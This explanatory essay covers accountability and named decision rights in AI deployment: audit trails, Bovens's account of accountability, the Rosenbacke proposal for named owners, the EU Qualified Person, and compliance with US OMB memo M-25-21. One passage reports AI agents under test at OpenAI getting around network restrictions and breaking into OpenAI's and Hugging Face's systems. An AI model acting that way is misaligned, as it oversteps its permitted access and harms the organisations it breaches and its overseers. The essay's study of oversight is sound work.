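# Accountability and named decision rights in AI deployment: what an audit trail must show

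## What it means for a deployment decision to be governed

Accountability in AI deployment concerns who may decide to put an AI system into use, on what evidence, who can question or stop the decision, and what record it leaves. Banks make such decisions about chatbots that answer mortgage questions, hospitals about software that drafts clinical notes, and AI companies about the models they sell. Most of the ideas predate these systems. Political scientists worked out what it means to hold an official to account, and philosophers of computing asked why so often no one is held responsible for harm from software.

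After an error, organisations often cannot work out which version of a system was live, who approved its release or why someone changed it. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026), Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian attribute this to evidence being scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads, if anyone recorded it at all.

### What counts as a deployment decision

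A deployment decision is a decision to put an AI system into use, widen its use, or change it significantly. Widening use counts even if the software stays the same. For example, if a hospital has tried a note-drafting assistant in one clinic and now wants it on every ward, the assistant will be used with new patients and can fail in new ways.

Changes after release are easier to miss. A language model works from a prompt (standing instructions written by its operator) and often has tools, such as a database it can query. An engineer can rewrite the prompt or attach a tool in an afternoon and, without changing the model, make the system behave differently from the one someone approved. Ojewale and colleagues therefore want organisations to version prompts, tool definitions and safety policies, so that every change has a recorded author and time. They are concerned with changes that could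 plausibly explain a change in outcomes, rather than with every small setting. That is a sensible reading of "in a way that matters".

Waivers belong on the list too. A waiver is a recorded permission to skip a required safeguard, with reasons and limits. Suppose a company requires a bias test before launch, the test is not ready, and a manager allows the system to run without it for thirty days. The system has not changed, but the manager has changed the conditions under which it may run and accepted a risk that the rule was meant to exclude.

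A definition of a governed deployment decision must specify which earlier decisions it covers. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that a release is the last of potentially hundreds of decisions. It calls for a record of the earlier ones that made the release inevitable, such as which evaluations a laboratory ran and which incidents it classed as minor. This is reasonable, since an approver may have little left to decide by launch day. But if the definition covered every choice made during training, nobody could tell an approval from ordinary work. One solution is to use checkpoints, which are points in development or use that nobody may pass without a recorded decision. An organisation can place several of them well before launch.

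An organisation can also deploy a system without deciding to. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) lists a recommendation that becomes operational by default as one of the failures of authorisation. Staff start to rely on a pilot, the pilot never ends, and after a year it is how they do their work.

An approval also needs a scope: the version, purpose, users, settings and period it covers. Without one, it sets almost no limits. If version 2.1 of an assistant is approved for adult primary care until 30 June, a reviewer can check whether anyone breached those terms.

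### Who contributed, who decided, who answers, who pays

Ojewale and colleagues construct a case that shows the differences between four words that everyday speech treats as interchangeable. A vendor trains NoteAssist, a system that drafts visit summaries and follow-up plans for doctors. A health system's clinical leadership and informatics committee review the test reports and approve a limited rollout, on the understanding that clinicians will check every draft. Months later, the patient safety office notices a cluster of delayed follow-ups after abnormal test results, many of them from visits where the clinician had used NoteAssist.

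Responsibility, in the sense of having contributed to the outcome, may be shared by the vendor's engineers, the committee and any clinician who accepted a draft unread. The decision right, meaning recognised authority to approve, refuse, change or stop a deployment, lay with the leadership and the committee; the engineers had no say over whether the hospital used their product. Accountability falls on whoever must explain and justify the rollout to someone who can question it and impose consequences. For example, the committee's chair might answer to the health system's board. Liability is the legal question of who must compensate an injured patient. A court might hold the vendor or the health system liable without finding that any one person chose badly.

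Responsibility, accountability and liability need not coincide, and assuming that they do leads to faulty arguments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that writers frequently conflate responsibility with liability, and so overlook the parts of responsibility that compensation does not cover. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, distinguishes contributing to an outcome from having to answer for it, and argues that the two should match. If they do not, people are penalised for things they could not affect, and the penalties stop shaping behaviour.

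A decision right can belong to an office. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that Microsoft's safety framework for its most capable models gives the final decision on deployment to "Executive Officers (or their delegates)". The framework specifies the case that the officers must receive first, including an argument that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. A named approver, by contrast, is an identified person whose recorded approval authorises a deployment. Microsoft's wording does not identify that person, so someone must record which officer or delegate agreed.

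The approver usually signs a risk acceptance, a statement by someone with authority that the remaining risk is known and the deployment may go ahead. The idea has a long history in computer security. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, describes an *authorizing official* as someone who can "formally assume responsibility" for operating an information system at an acceptable level of risk. The signature alone is weak evidence, though. According to *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, the person who authorises must have access to the relevant uncertainty and a real opportunity to alter, limit or refuse the action. The same work sensibly adds that there is little benefit in requiring an executive to reconstruct every operation of a model.

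Stop authority is the power to halt a deployment, not just to advise or warn. An outside evaluator who may publish an alarming report has influence, perhaps a lot, but lacks stop authority because only someone else can switch the system off.

### Accountability as a relation

Writers on AI mostly borrow their account of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens, who developed it to find out whether the institutions of the European Union answered to anyone. The word had become too agreeable to be useful, and *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) compares it to "a dustbin filled with good intentions". Bovens therefore defines it narrowly. An actor is accountable when it must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which may be a single person or a body such as a court. The forum can question the actor and judge the answer, and the actor may face consequences.

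Bovens's definition of accountability requires a forum, so publishing information is not enough. A company can post its test results on a website without any particular body ever examining them. The actor must also have an obligation to the forum, which rules out a voluntary briefing that the company can cancel at will, although Bovens allows the obligation to be informal or even self-imposed. A press release does not qualify either, because the forum must be able to question the account.

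The last clause is the most disputed. Some scholars hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens disagrees, arguing that the possibility of sanctions, even if no one imposes them, separates being held to account from merely providing information. He then softens "sanctions" to "consequences" because ombudsmen in many countries secure redress without the power to punish, and because forums sometimes reward actors. Consequences can be a fine, a ruined reputation, or a veto that blocks the actor's decision. They can also come from a body other than the forum, as when an audit office exposes waste and parliament then puts pressure on the minister.

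Answerability is the part of accountability that involves explaining decisions, without facing consequences for them. A record on its own provides only answerability, as Rosenbacke and colleagues observe. If the chair of the NoteAssist committee can produce a flawless file, but the board that reads it can neither withdraw the system nor discipline anyone, the hospital has only answerability.

Bovens also distinguishes accountability from control. Control includes direct orders, budgets and laws, which can steer conduct without anyone having to explain it. An organisation can easily have either one without the other. For example, a technician with a kill switch controls an AI system, but the technician's employer may not be accountable for having launched it.

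His definition leaves open who should fill the two roles. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, answer this using moral philosophy, in which people are to blame if they cause harm through faulty action. On their account, anyone who is blameworthy is almost always an accountable actor, and anyone who suffers the harm almost always belongs in the forum. For NoteAssist, the forum would then include the patients with late follow-ups, or someone who represents them, as well as the board. An actor may well face several forums at once. Courts, auditors, professional bodies and elected politicians ask for different information and apply different standards, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes.

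### Why harm from software often has no owner

Forums have a similar difficulty identifying the actor. Thompson (1980) called this the "problem of many hands" in government, where many officials contribute to a policy in many ways, so it is hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any of them. He argued that blaming whoever is at the top, or everyone together, distorts the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask what each person caused and whether they acted willingly.

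Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing in 1996. As Cooper and colleagues retell her argument, it arises at four levels. First, no single person at a software company is responsible for all the development decisions. Second, separate groups of engineers write separate parts of a program, and often add parts from elsewhere. Third, the finished program depends on other programs, which may be unreliable. Fourth, it runs on hardware, and investigators may struggle to tell a fault in the code from a fault in the machine. At every level, the most visible cause of a mishap can be far removed from anyone's decision.

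Machine learning makes this worse. One group frames the task and picks the data, another trains the model, others compare versions and choose the one that scores best, and others monitor it in use. Many teams start from a model another company trained, so one of their components was itself built by many people. AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating other software, lengthen the chain further. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that responsibility, control and knowledge become so fragmented that no participant sees the whole risk. It also finds that the outside firms that supply agents' tools are often neither providers of general-purpose models nor providers of AI systems, the EU AI Act's two main categories.

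Suppose, in the NoteAssist case, that the training notes rarely mentioned follow-up for abnormal scans. The engineer who selected them did not know which clinics would use the product. The committee read the evaluation reports but never saw the notes. The clinicians assumed that the committee had tested for this problem. Each can truthfully say that someone else took the decisive step. Thompson describes the general pattern, in which those who know about a defect may lack the power to fix it and those with the power may not know about it. Even after investigators have assigned all the individual blame they can find, it may not account for all of the harm. Staff turnover also leaves the organisation with what Bovens calls "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions", because people leave before anyone learns that their rules worked badly.

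Individuals can still be held responsible despite these problems. The official commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 chose not to assign individual blame, and Thompson notes that its account of management failures lapsed into sentences that named no one, such as that information "was not shared". Anyone who wanted to redesign the relevant jobs could not tell from the account whose job had failed. Thompson proposes appointing particular people in advance to oversee how an organisation is set up and to answer for its defects. He admits the irony that this creates more hands, though with more precisely defined duties. Cooper and colleagues are also fairly optimistic, and regard tracing harm through borrowed models as a technical challenge that can be met. Both remedies depend on records made at the time.

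### Records, checks and what surrounds them

An audit trail is a time-ordered record of events and decisions that lets a reviewer reconstruct what happened and who authorised it. The term comes from computer security, where it can have a narrower meaning. One of NIST's definitions covers only who accessed a system and what they did there. Ojewale and colleagues add approvals and want the trail to be tamper-evident, meaning that later changes can be detected, though not prevented. In their software, each entry carries a digital fingerprint computed from its own contents and the previous entry's fingerprint, so if someone edits an old entry, the fingerprints no longer match.

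An audit trail combines a system log with a decision record. Machines log versions, settings, inputs and outputs, while people record approvals, refusals, waivers, objections and reasons. A reviewer needs both, because the log can show when a new prompt went live but not whether anyone with authority approved it or a colleague objected, and the decision record cannot establish which version actually ran. Ojewale and colleagues link the two with shared identifiers, so that an approval points to the exact model and deployment it covers, along with its owner, rationale and any constraints. Even a complete trail shows only the sequence of events, and people still have to work out the causes.

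A self-check is a test, filter or report that an AI system runs on its own behaviour. An elaborate example is *SAFESHIELD* (2026), a safety framework for small language models, which records every safety decision made while the model runs, including decisions not to intervene, along with the policy applied, the evidence consulted and the outcome. A governance architecture consists of the people, powers, checkpoints and records outside an AI system that determine whether it may run. For a filter that blocks dangerous answers, for example, the architecture determines who may switch it off, who is told when that happens, and who can withdraw the whole system if the filter keeps failing. Whether a self-check can ever amount to governance is disputed.

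### Four views of what "governed" requires

There is no single legal definition of a governed deployment decision. *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance* (Sawaf, 2026) recounts three decades of scholarly complaints that the word "governance" is loose, and the rules that bear on AI each define a different part of what it means. NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* calls for a senior official to determine whether the risk of operating a system is acceptable, while Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires automatic logging for high-risk systems. A deployment could meet one of these requirements without meeting the other.

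There are four views of what matters most in governing a deployment decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues base governance on a named person who had the authority to refuse, approved the deployment, and must answer for it. Ojewale and colleagues base it on a record from which a reviewer can reconstruct what changed, when, and on whose authority. Company frameworks such as Microsoft's base it on the organisation's procedures, so a decision counts as governed once it has gone through the prescribed assessments and reached the officers entitled to make it. In *We Need AI Systems That Can Govern Themselves*, a post for the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, the engineer Rahul Chandel bases it on checks inside the AI system that would enforce rules people have set and refer difficult cases back to them.

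## The case for a named person behind every deployment

An AI system reaches patients, customers or the public because somebody decided to release it, extend it or let it keep running. Rosenbacke and colleagues base their case on the person who makes that decision. They think the debate about AI has concentrated on the machine and neglected the people who should control it. They published in October 2026, a month after the heads of the largest AI laboratories had said that progress was too fast and that none of them could slow it alone. They want each laboratory to state who could make it slow down, though they don't ask any laboratory to do so.

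The best argument for naming a person behind every deployment is that other approaches to governance end up needing one, because only a person can give reasons, respond to objections and have something to lose. Suppose a hospital's log shows exactly when an engineer changed a prompt and which patients were harmed afterwards. If nobody had the authority to refuse the change, investigators have found a cause but have no one to ask why the hospital took the risk. Procedures have the same problem when they end in a committee whose members each assumed that someone else had weighed the danger. A filter inside the system can block a bad answer, but someone has to decide what to do about the system if the filter keeps firing.

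### What it takes to control a system

Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as something that specific people or institutions must be able to exercise. They must be able to notice when something is seriously wrong, object to the decision, and block, halt or restrict the action before it is too late to affect the outcome. Whoever has this ability must also answer for failing to use it.

Under this definition, the power to warn, audit or recommend a halt does not amount to control. When a decision cannot be reversed, a person has control only before it takes effect. For example, once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it cannot call back the copies.

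This definition makes accountability part of control, whereas Bovens kept the two separate. The difference is partly one of wording, but in practice it means that a manager who could have stopped a launch and did nothing must also explain the inaction.

The paper then separates technical from institutional control. Technical control concerns whether anyone can monitor, constrain or stop the system. Institutional control concerns whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that someone should. The paper focuses on institutional control and assumes that engineers will supply the technical half, since people cannot stop a system they cannot monitor. In September 2026, for example, Microsoft's AI division published a draft code under which its models must never resist correction or shutdown. The paper calls that the right rule for the machine,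 but the rule does not specify who can shut a model down or who decides to do it.

Between May and July 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI got around network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of another company, Hugging Face. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May, but nobody grasped its wider significance until an audit in July. Monitoring had worked, at least in part, but what it picked up did not lead to a decision for about two months. A named owner might also have misread the traffic, but it would have been that person's job to find out what it meant.

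### Four things an answer must contain

Any company can say that its people are in control, so Rosenbacke and colleagues hold that a company must name at least an owner, a date, a number and a stop.

The owner has to be a person with defined authority whom others can later ask for reasons, not a committee, function or job title. The paper is not entirely consistent on this, since it elsewhere refers to the "named person or body" that owned a decision, but the strict version suits its purpose better. A committee can still deliberate, but one member has to own the result. Microsoft's "Executive Officers (or their delegates)" would not meet this requirement.

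The date is when the arrangement took effect or will take effect. A reviewer can use it to rule out an arrangement that the company set up after the launch it was supposed to govern.

The number must be one an outsider can measure, such as how many decisions the company recorded, how many were challenged, how many changed as a result, or how long the checking took.

Somebody must have used the stop, or tested it in front of an independent observer. A company that has done neither can still give a valid answer by admitting it. The paper prefers a plain "we have not yet stopped anything" to an outline of procedures.

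They most value the count of decisions that changed after a challenge, before anyone needed to stop anything. They do not treat the number of stops as a score, because frequent stops could mean that supervisors are vigilant or that earlier work was so poor that problems kept reaching the final check. A company could also game the count of changed decisions by logging trivial objections and accepting them all, so a reader would need to see some of the changes as well as the total.

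A passing answer for NoteAssist, the system that drafts visit summaries for doctors, might contain the following claims. The hospital gives the name of its chief medical officer, who has had the power to withdraw NoteAssist since 1 February. The hospital recorded eleven decisions about the system this year, of which four were challenged and two were changed. In a drill on 9 March, with an outside auditor present, the officer had NoteAssist switched off on every ward within forty minutes. These claims are worth asking for because each could be checked and found false.

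### A record in five stages

The paper's first measure is to assign a named person to every consequential decision and to keep a record of the decision through five stages. Here is how this might look for the NoteAssist rollout.

| Stage | A possible entry |
|---|---|
| Who supplied the evidence | The vendor's test team and two members of the hospital's informatics staff, with their reports attached |
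| Who challenged the decision, and what they said | A patient safety doctor, 14 May: the test notes contain very few abnormal scans |
| Who decided | The chief medical officer, 20 May: go ahead in two clinics only, because clinicians will check every draft |
| Whether anyone could still stop and undo it | The IT department can withdraw NoteAssist within an hour, but nobody can give a patient back the weeks lost to a missed follow-up |
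| What happened afterwards | Added in November: the patient safety office found a cluster of delayed follow-ups |

The hospital has to write the first four entries before the rollout begins. If staff write down the doctor's objection in November, the record shows that someone heard it, but not that it could have changed anything. People's accounts of their reasons also change once they know how things turned out. An officer who writes on 20 May that clinicians will check every draft has made a prediction that others can test, whereas writing it in November would only defend a decision already made.

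Earlier decisions, such as which training environments a laboratory's staff filtered, need their own entries in the audit trail. In the hospital's case, someone chose the test notes. If that person left out abnormal scans, the chief medical officer received a report that was reassuring because of the omission but did not mention it.

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that the owner must be senior enough for the name to mean something, and that the organisation must not be able to erase the trail by replacing that person. The challenger's pay and promotion must not depend on the decision going through. Challengers also need protection like that of Toyota production-line workers, any of whom can pull the "andon cord" and stop the factory without punishment. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore give the public only a summary of the record, which would name the owner, including one who overrode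 a warning, but not the challengers. An outside supervisor, which they propose as a separate measure, would read the full record.

A serious bad outcome, or a credible sign that the process had failed, would trigger a public review. The reviewers would judge the decision rather than its outcome, asking whether the owner disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty, answered the warning in writing and left the critic alone. The proposal's rationale comes from medicine, where a surgeon judged by death rates can improve the figures by refusing the sickest patients. A hospital approver judged by incidents could similarly improve the record by rejecting useful systems or choosing wards where staff rarely report problems.

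I would expect trouble at two points here.

An organisation can fully document a reckless decision, and its written answer to a warning may still be a bad one. Reviewers would therefore have to judge whether a competent person could have accepted the risk on that evidence, which is harder than checking that a document exists. Reckless decisions that happen to end well would also mostly escape review, since reviews would most likely follow bad outcomes.

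### The Qualified Person

For decades, medicine manufacturers in the EU have needed a named person to certify each batch before they can sell it. This person, called a Qualified Person, must have training prescribed by law.

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001) requires a company to have the services of at least one such person to obtain a manufacturing licence. Candidates normally need a university course of at least four years in a science such as pharmacy, medicine or chemistry, covering twelve basic subjects, including organic chemistry and toxicology. They also need practical experience, usually two years, of analysing and testing medicines at a licensed manufacturer. The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), its detailed guidance on releasing batches, adds that they must know in detail the steps they take responsibility for.

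Few approvals of AI systems have a scope as exact as the Qualified Person's certificate for a batch of medicine. The Qualified Person certifies that the manufacturer made and checked the batch according to the law, good manufacturing practice (the EU's quality rules for medicine factories) and the marketing authorisation. The authorisation is the regulator's permission to sell the medicine, and it sets out how the company must make and test it. The certificate gives the product, its strength, the batch number and the destination countries, and ends with a first-person statement, a name, a signature and a date.

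Qualified Persons can delegate most of their work on a batch of medicine. The European Commission lists three duties they must see to personally, including making sure that the certification goes into a register, and twenty-one they may delegate, such as checking that audits have taken place, that records are complete and that test results meet the specification. They have to rely on the company's quality system, but they should have continuing assurance that it is reliable. If several sites in the EU make parts of a batch, a Qualified Person at each one signs for the work done there, and they agree in writing who is responsible for what.

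This is a good reply to the objection that too many people build an AI system for one person to answer for its release, because medicines have long supply chains too. The signatures from each site also show how earlier decisions can stay visible without the final approver repeating them.

The register must be kept up to date as work proceeds and remain available to inspectors for at least five years. Until the batch is certified, it stays at the factory or travels under quarantine to another approved site. Labels, separate storage or computer controls keep an unsigned batch out of saleable stock. A hospital could set up a similar control with software that blocks any version of NoteAssist without a matching approval.

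Qualified Persons face personal consequences if they fail in their duties. Under the European Parliament and Council directive, member states must enforce those duties through administrative measures or a professional code of conduct, and may suspend a Qualified Person as soon as disciplinary proceedings begin. Qualified Persons are not at risk merely because a patient reacts badly to a medicine that met every requirement, so they are close to being judged on their decisions rather than on outcomes. The company that holds the marketing authorisation remains ultimately responsible for the medicine's safety, quality and efficacy.

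The manufacturer must give Qualified Persons the means to do their work, and the authorities must be told immediately if one is replaced unexpectedly. The notice makes it harder to remove someone quietly for refusing a batch. But Qualified Persons have limited independence because they work for the manufacturer, and a licence holder with the right qualifications may even serve as their own Qualified Person. Rosenbacke and colleagues would not accept a challenger in that position.

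The Qualified Person role will survive the EU's reform of its medicines law. The reform enters into force on 23 December 2026 and mostly applies from December 2028, according to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026). The compromise text that the Council of the EU circulated in February 2026 keeps the register and requires the Qualified Person to live and work in the Union. It also extends a suspension to all the manufacturing licences concerned, so a suspended person could not keep certifying under another of them.

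### An AI system rarely has a specification

The comparison with AI is weakest for the parts of the Qualified Person's job that are easiest to check. Test results for a batch must fall within limits that a regulator has already approved. The regulator also decided separately, before the factory could sell any of the medicine, that its benefits outweigh its side effects. Even when something unexpected happens during manufacture, the Qualified Person has little discretion. They may certify the batch only if it meets its registered specifications and an assessment finds that the effect on quality, safety and efficacy is negligible.

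The chief medical officer has no such document for NoteAssist. No regulator has registered how many follow-ups it may omit, so the officer has to choose the limit as well as judge whether the system meets it, perhaps with a launch date approaching. Two sensible officers could read the same NoteAssist reports and disagree, whereas two chemists who test the same batch should get the same answer. Old notes are also a weaker guide to next year's patients than a sample of tablets is to the rest of its batch, because the factory tried to make the tablets identical.

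An organisation can close part of this gap by writing its own specification. Before testing starts, the hospital could require NoteAssist to mention the follow-up for at least 98% of the abnormal results in a fixed set of notes. The named approver would then certify that version 2.1 had passed. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the equivalent in clinical trials, where researchers write down in advance what counts as a pass so that they cannot change it to fit the result.

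Someone still has to decide that 98% is enough. That decision matters more than certifying the system, and it is closer to the regulator's job than to the Qualified Person's. A record for an AI system should therefore show both who set the standard and who certified that the system met it. If one signature covers both, a reviewer cannot tell whether the approver misjudged the system or accepted too low a standard.

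The paper concedes much of this, calling the old mechanisms "principles, not proof". Its precedents come from slower fields, each within one country's borders, where people could describe most risks in advance and undo most mistakes.

### One "no-go" holds the rocket

A rocket launch may be a closer model for judgements that no specification can settle. Rosenbacke and colleagues take the example from the memoir of Gene Kranz, a NASA flight director. Before lift-off, every station in mission control answers "go" or "no-go" in turn, and a single "no-go" holds the launch. Someone with a doubt doesn't have to win an argument first, and silence can't pass for agreement because every station has to answer. A hospital could poll its heads of patient safety, privacy and IT security in the same way before extending NoteAssist to a new ward.

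The poll gives objectors more power than the five-stage record does. In the record, the owner can override a challenge by giving a written reason, while in the poll one refusal is enough. The paper uses both models but doesn't specify when each should apply. The harm from waiting seems a sensible guide. A rocket can usually launch another day, but an explosion is irreversible. If a hospital is piloting a system in a single clinic and can end the pilot within an hour, a named override is probably enough, and giving every department a veto could block useful systems for little gain. For irreversible decisions, the paper calls for "two keys", so that nobody can go ahead alone.

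### When the name is decoration

Rosenbacke and colleagues warn about their own proposal: "If the record can change nothing, the name is decoration." An owner's explanation must be able to lead to a correction, help for the people harmed, a change in the organisation or a penalty. The Qualified Person's register meets this condition because inspectors can read it and the state can suspend the person who signed. If neither the board nor any outsider opens the NoteAssist register, the chief medical officer's signature cannot lead to any of these outcomes.

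Raising the stakes for the individual is only a partial remedy. The paper predicts that people with too much personal exposure will choose whichever decision is easiest to defend. Reviewing the process instead of the outcome reduces that temptation without removing it. The paper also acknowledges that a complex failure will not always trace back to one decision or one person. Naming someone is meant to prevent committees from obscuring who made a decision, not to make one person take the blame for a whole institution.

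They are more confident about the commercial benefits. They argue that a company can deploy faster if it can show who checked a system and who could have stopped it, because it can then defend every decision. They add that surgeons, pilots and auditors all sign for their work and none is slower for it. They offer no measurements for either claim, and three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review. The commercial argument also depends on customers, insurers and investors asking who signed. The authors acknowledge that if nobody asks, the first company to adopt the practice pays for it and gets nothing in return.

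## Government rules that require a signature before deployment

In the United States, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) requires federal agencies to name an approver. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the part of the White House that sets management rules for federal agencies, issued this memorandum, known as M-25-21.

The memorandum is mainly meant to speed up the use of AI, and it tells agencies to cut "bureaucratic bottlenecks". It replaced a 2024 Biden administration memorandum but kept many of the same safeguards. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply these safeguards to their riskiest uses of AI or stop those uses. The deadline offers an unusual chance to see what happens when agencies across a whole government must meet a signature requirement by the same date.

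### Which uses need a signature

The duty covers only what OMB calls high-impact AI. A use is high-impact if the AI's output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The definition covers effects on privacy, health, infrastructure, sensitive government assets, and access to housing, credit, jobs or critical government services.

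The memorandum also lists fifteen kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for the agency's action. They include diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, detecting fraud against government services and screening applicants for federal jobs. An official who decides that a listed use does not meet the definition of high-impact must notify the agency's Chief AI Officer in writing, but does not need approval. The Chief AI Officer, whom each agency head appoints to lead its work on AI, can reverse that decision at any time.

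Suppose a federal hospital wanted to use NoteAssist. Treatment is on the list, but the hospital could argue that clinicians check every draft and treat patients on their own judgement, so the draft is not a principal basis for anything. Yet this kind of assistance may have harmed the patients whose follow-ups were late. OMB partly anticipates the argument by stating that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. But it does not define how much an official must rely on an output before it becomes a principal basis, and most of the later disputes are about that phrase.

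### What the signer must have seen

Before an agency deploys a high-impact use, it must complete an impact assessment with seven parts:

1. The intended purpose and expected benefit, compared with how the agency does the work now.
2. The quality of the data and the model's capability, and whether they suit the purpose.
3. The possible effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, both of using the AI and of not using it, with plans to reduce any harm.
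4. A schedule for repeating the assessment, including after significant modifications.
5. The direct costs and expected savings.
6. The results of an independent review.
7. The signature of the individual who accepts the risk.

The reviewer must work inside the agency and must not have been involved in developing the system. The assessment must include any comments from the reviewer about concerns or gaps, and the person accepting the risk must have those comments when making the decision. If a reviewer of NoteAssist had written that the test notes contained few abnormal scans, the signer could not later claim to have been unaware of the gap.

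This covers much of the five-stage record that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose, since it preserves the evidence, the challenge and the decision. It is weaker than their proposal because the signer doesn't have to answer the reviewer's comments and the reviewer's independence is limited. Someone who took no part in development may still report to the manager who wants the system launched.

OMB also disagrees with them about rank. It wants trained officials "at the lowest appropriate level" to accept the risk, rather than a senior owner, and encourages agencies to choose whoever is accountable for what the AI use is meant to achieve. That person probably knows the work best and will have to deal with the consequences of a failure. But they also have the most to gain from a launch, and a junior official may find it hard to refuse a system that the head of the agency has already announced.

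OMB treats this process as separate from computer security authorisation, so the signature does not replace the one that NIST's authorising official gives. A single tool can therefore need two risk acceptances, possibly from different people, and a reviewer who finds one in the file should not assume that it covers the other.

The assessment is one of seven required safeguards. The others are testing before deployment, monitoring afterwards, training for operators, human oversight, a route for appeals, and a way for users and the public to give feedback. Many agencies buy AI whose workings the vendor keeps private. They may test it by querying the service and observing the outputs, or by giving the vendor test data and obtaining the results. A signer should know when the vendor produced the results they are relying on, because the vendor wants to make the sale.

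### Waivers, pilots and the duty to stop

Waiving a safeguard requires more authority than accepting a risk. Only the Chief AI Officer can grant a waiver, after consulting other relevant officials, and the officer cannot delegate that power. The officer must determine in writing, based on a risk assessment of the particular system, that the safeguard would increase overall risks to safety or rights or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within thirty days and certify each year that it is still valid. These rules prevent project managers from quietly exempting their own projects. But the memorandum also makes Chief AI Officers responsible for promoting AI adoption, so they are not neutral judges of whether a safeguard impedes operations.

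To be exempt from the safeguards, a pilot must be limited in scale and duration, and the Chief AI Officer must certify that it may go ahead. The agency should let people who interact with the AI opt in and out where possible, and should still apply the safeguards where practicable. OMB sets no maximum length or number of users, so a pilot could run indefinitely.

If a deployed high-impact use lacks a required safeguard and has no waiver, the agency must "safely discontinue" it. Agencies must document their compliance and be ready to report it to OMB, which in Bovens's terms is the forum that can demand an explanation. The memorandum creates no rights for the public. If an AI system flags a person's benefits claim, that person can use whatever appeal the agency offers, but cannot rely on the memorandum to have the system switched off.

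The public learns about agencies' AI uses mostly from the inventories that agencies publish each year. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) sets nine questions about safeguards for every deployed high-impact use, including whether the agency has tested the system, completed an impact assessment and obtained an independent review. None covers who accepted the risk or what the reviewer objected to, so an agency can answer all nine without showing the public that anyone signed.

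### What agencies had done by the deadline

Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* reports 3,611 uses across 56 agencies, which classed 445 of them as high-impact. The Department of Veterans Affairs accounted for 215 of those. The totals exclude the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies.

Agencies' lists of their AI uses are a poor guide to how fast the government is adopting AI. Government Executive reports growth of 105% since 2024, while FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports nearly 70%, apparently because they start from different totals for 2024. NASA's list grew from 18 uses to 425, which the agency attributed to changes in reporting rather than any major change in its use of AI.

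The government technology news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*).

Veterans Affairs had the most to do, filling in the nine fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help clinicians review colonoscopies and breast exams. It also retired four other uses or moved them back to the pre-deployment stage. If missing safeguards were the reason, the rule had its intended effect in those four cases. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who helped write the Biden administration's policies, told FedScoop that the department's 2024 publication had given more detail than these answers on how it protected veterans. She said the department might be taking the same care as before, but the lack of information made her less confident that it was.

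The Department of Labor reported full compliance and told FedScoop that it had paused or discontinued any use that did not comply. Its new inventory lists one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from documents or data. The State Department retired one high-impact use, a pilot. Its other two had met some of the requirements, but their entries gave no information about an appeal process.

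NASA's statement did not match its inventory. A spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency had removed the uses that did not meet the requirements and that its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails. But the inventory listed the monitoring protocols for that use as in progress and the independent review as not completed. If the inventory was accurate, nobody could have accepted the risk after seeing the reviewer's finished comments, so even a signature on file would not have met OMB's requirement.

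The Environmental Protection Agency said it was still confirming the status of its existing uses, and its one deployed high-impact use had not met all the requirements. The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security neither replied nor published an update. Some may have complied on time without publishing anything, but outsiders could not tell. One of Homeland Security's high-impact uses was Mobile Fortify, an app agents use to photograph people and identify them by facial matching. In January, FedScoop had reported that the department was already using the app with several required safeguards incomplete.

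### How a new label removes the duty

The Department of Energy had deployed two high-impact uses of AI at its Oak Ridge laboratory, both versions of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. In April it reclassified both as not high-impact, so neither needed the safeguards or the signature. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system. The agencies made these changes around the time that the high-impact label would have required work, though the changes may well have been correct, since a general office assistant doesn't obviously belong in the same category as tools that identify criminal suspects.

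Agencies across the government presumed 110 AI uses to be high-impact but then determined that they were not. Valerie Wirtschafter, who studied the inventories at the Brookings Institution, told FedScoop that many agencies justified this by saying the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. She called the definition "extremely narrow". Friedler makes the more practical objection that most consequential systems inform a person who then decides, so it can be hard to tell whether the output was a principal basis. She thinks it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all.

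The share of uses under the stricter rules has also fallen. In 2024, agencies put about 16% of their uses in the two categories that then triggered safeguards. In 2025, they put 12% in the high-impact category. Part of the drop is probably due to the many research projects NASA added, rather than to the new definition.

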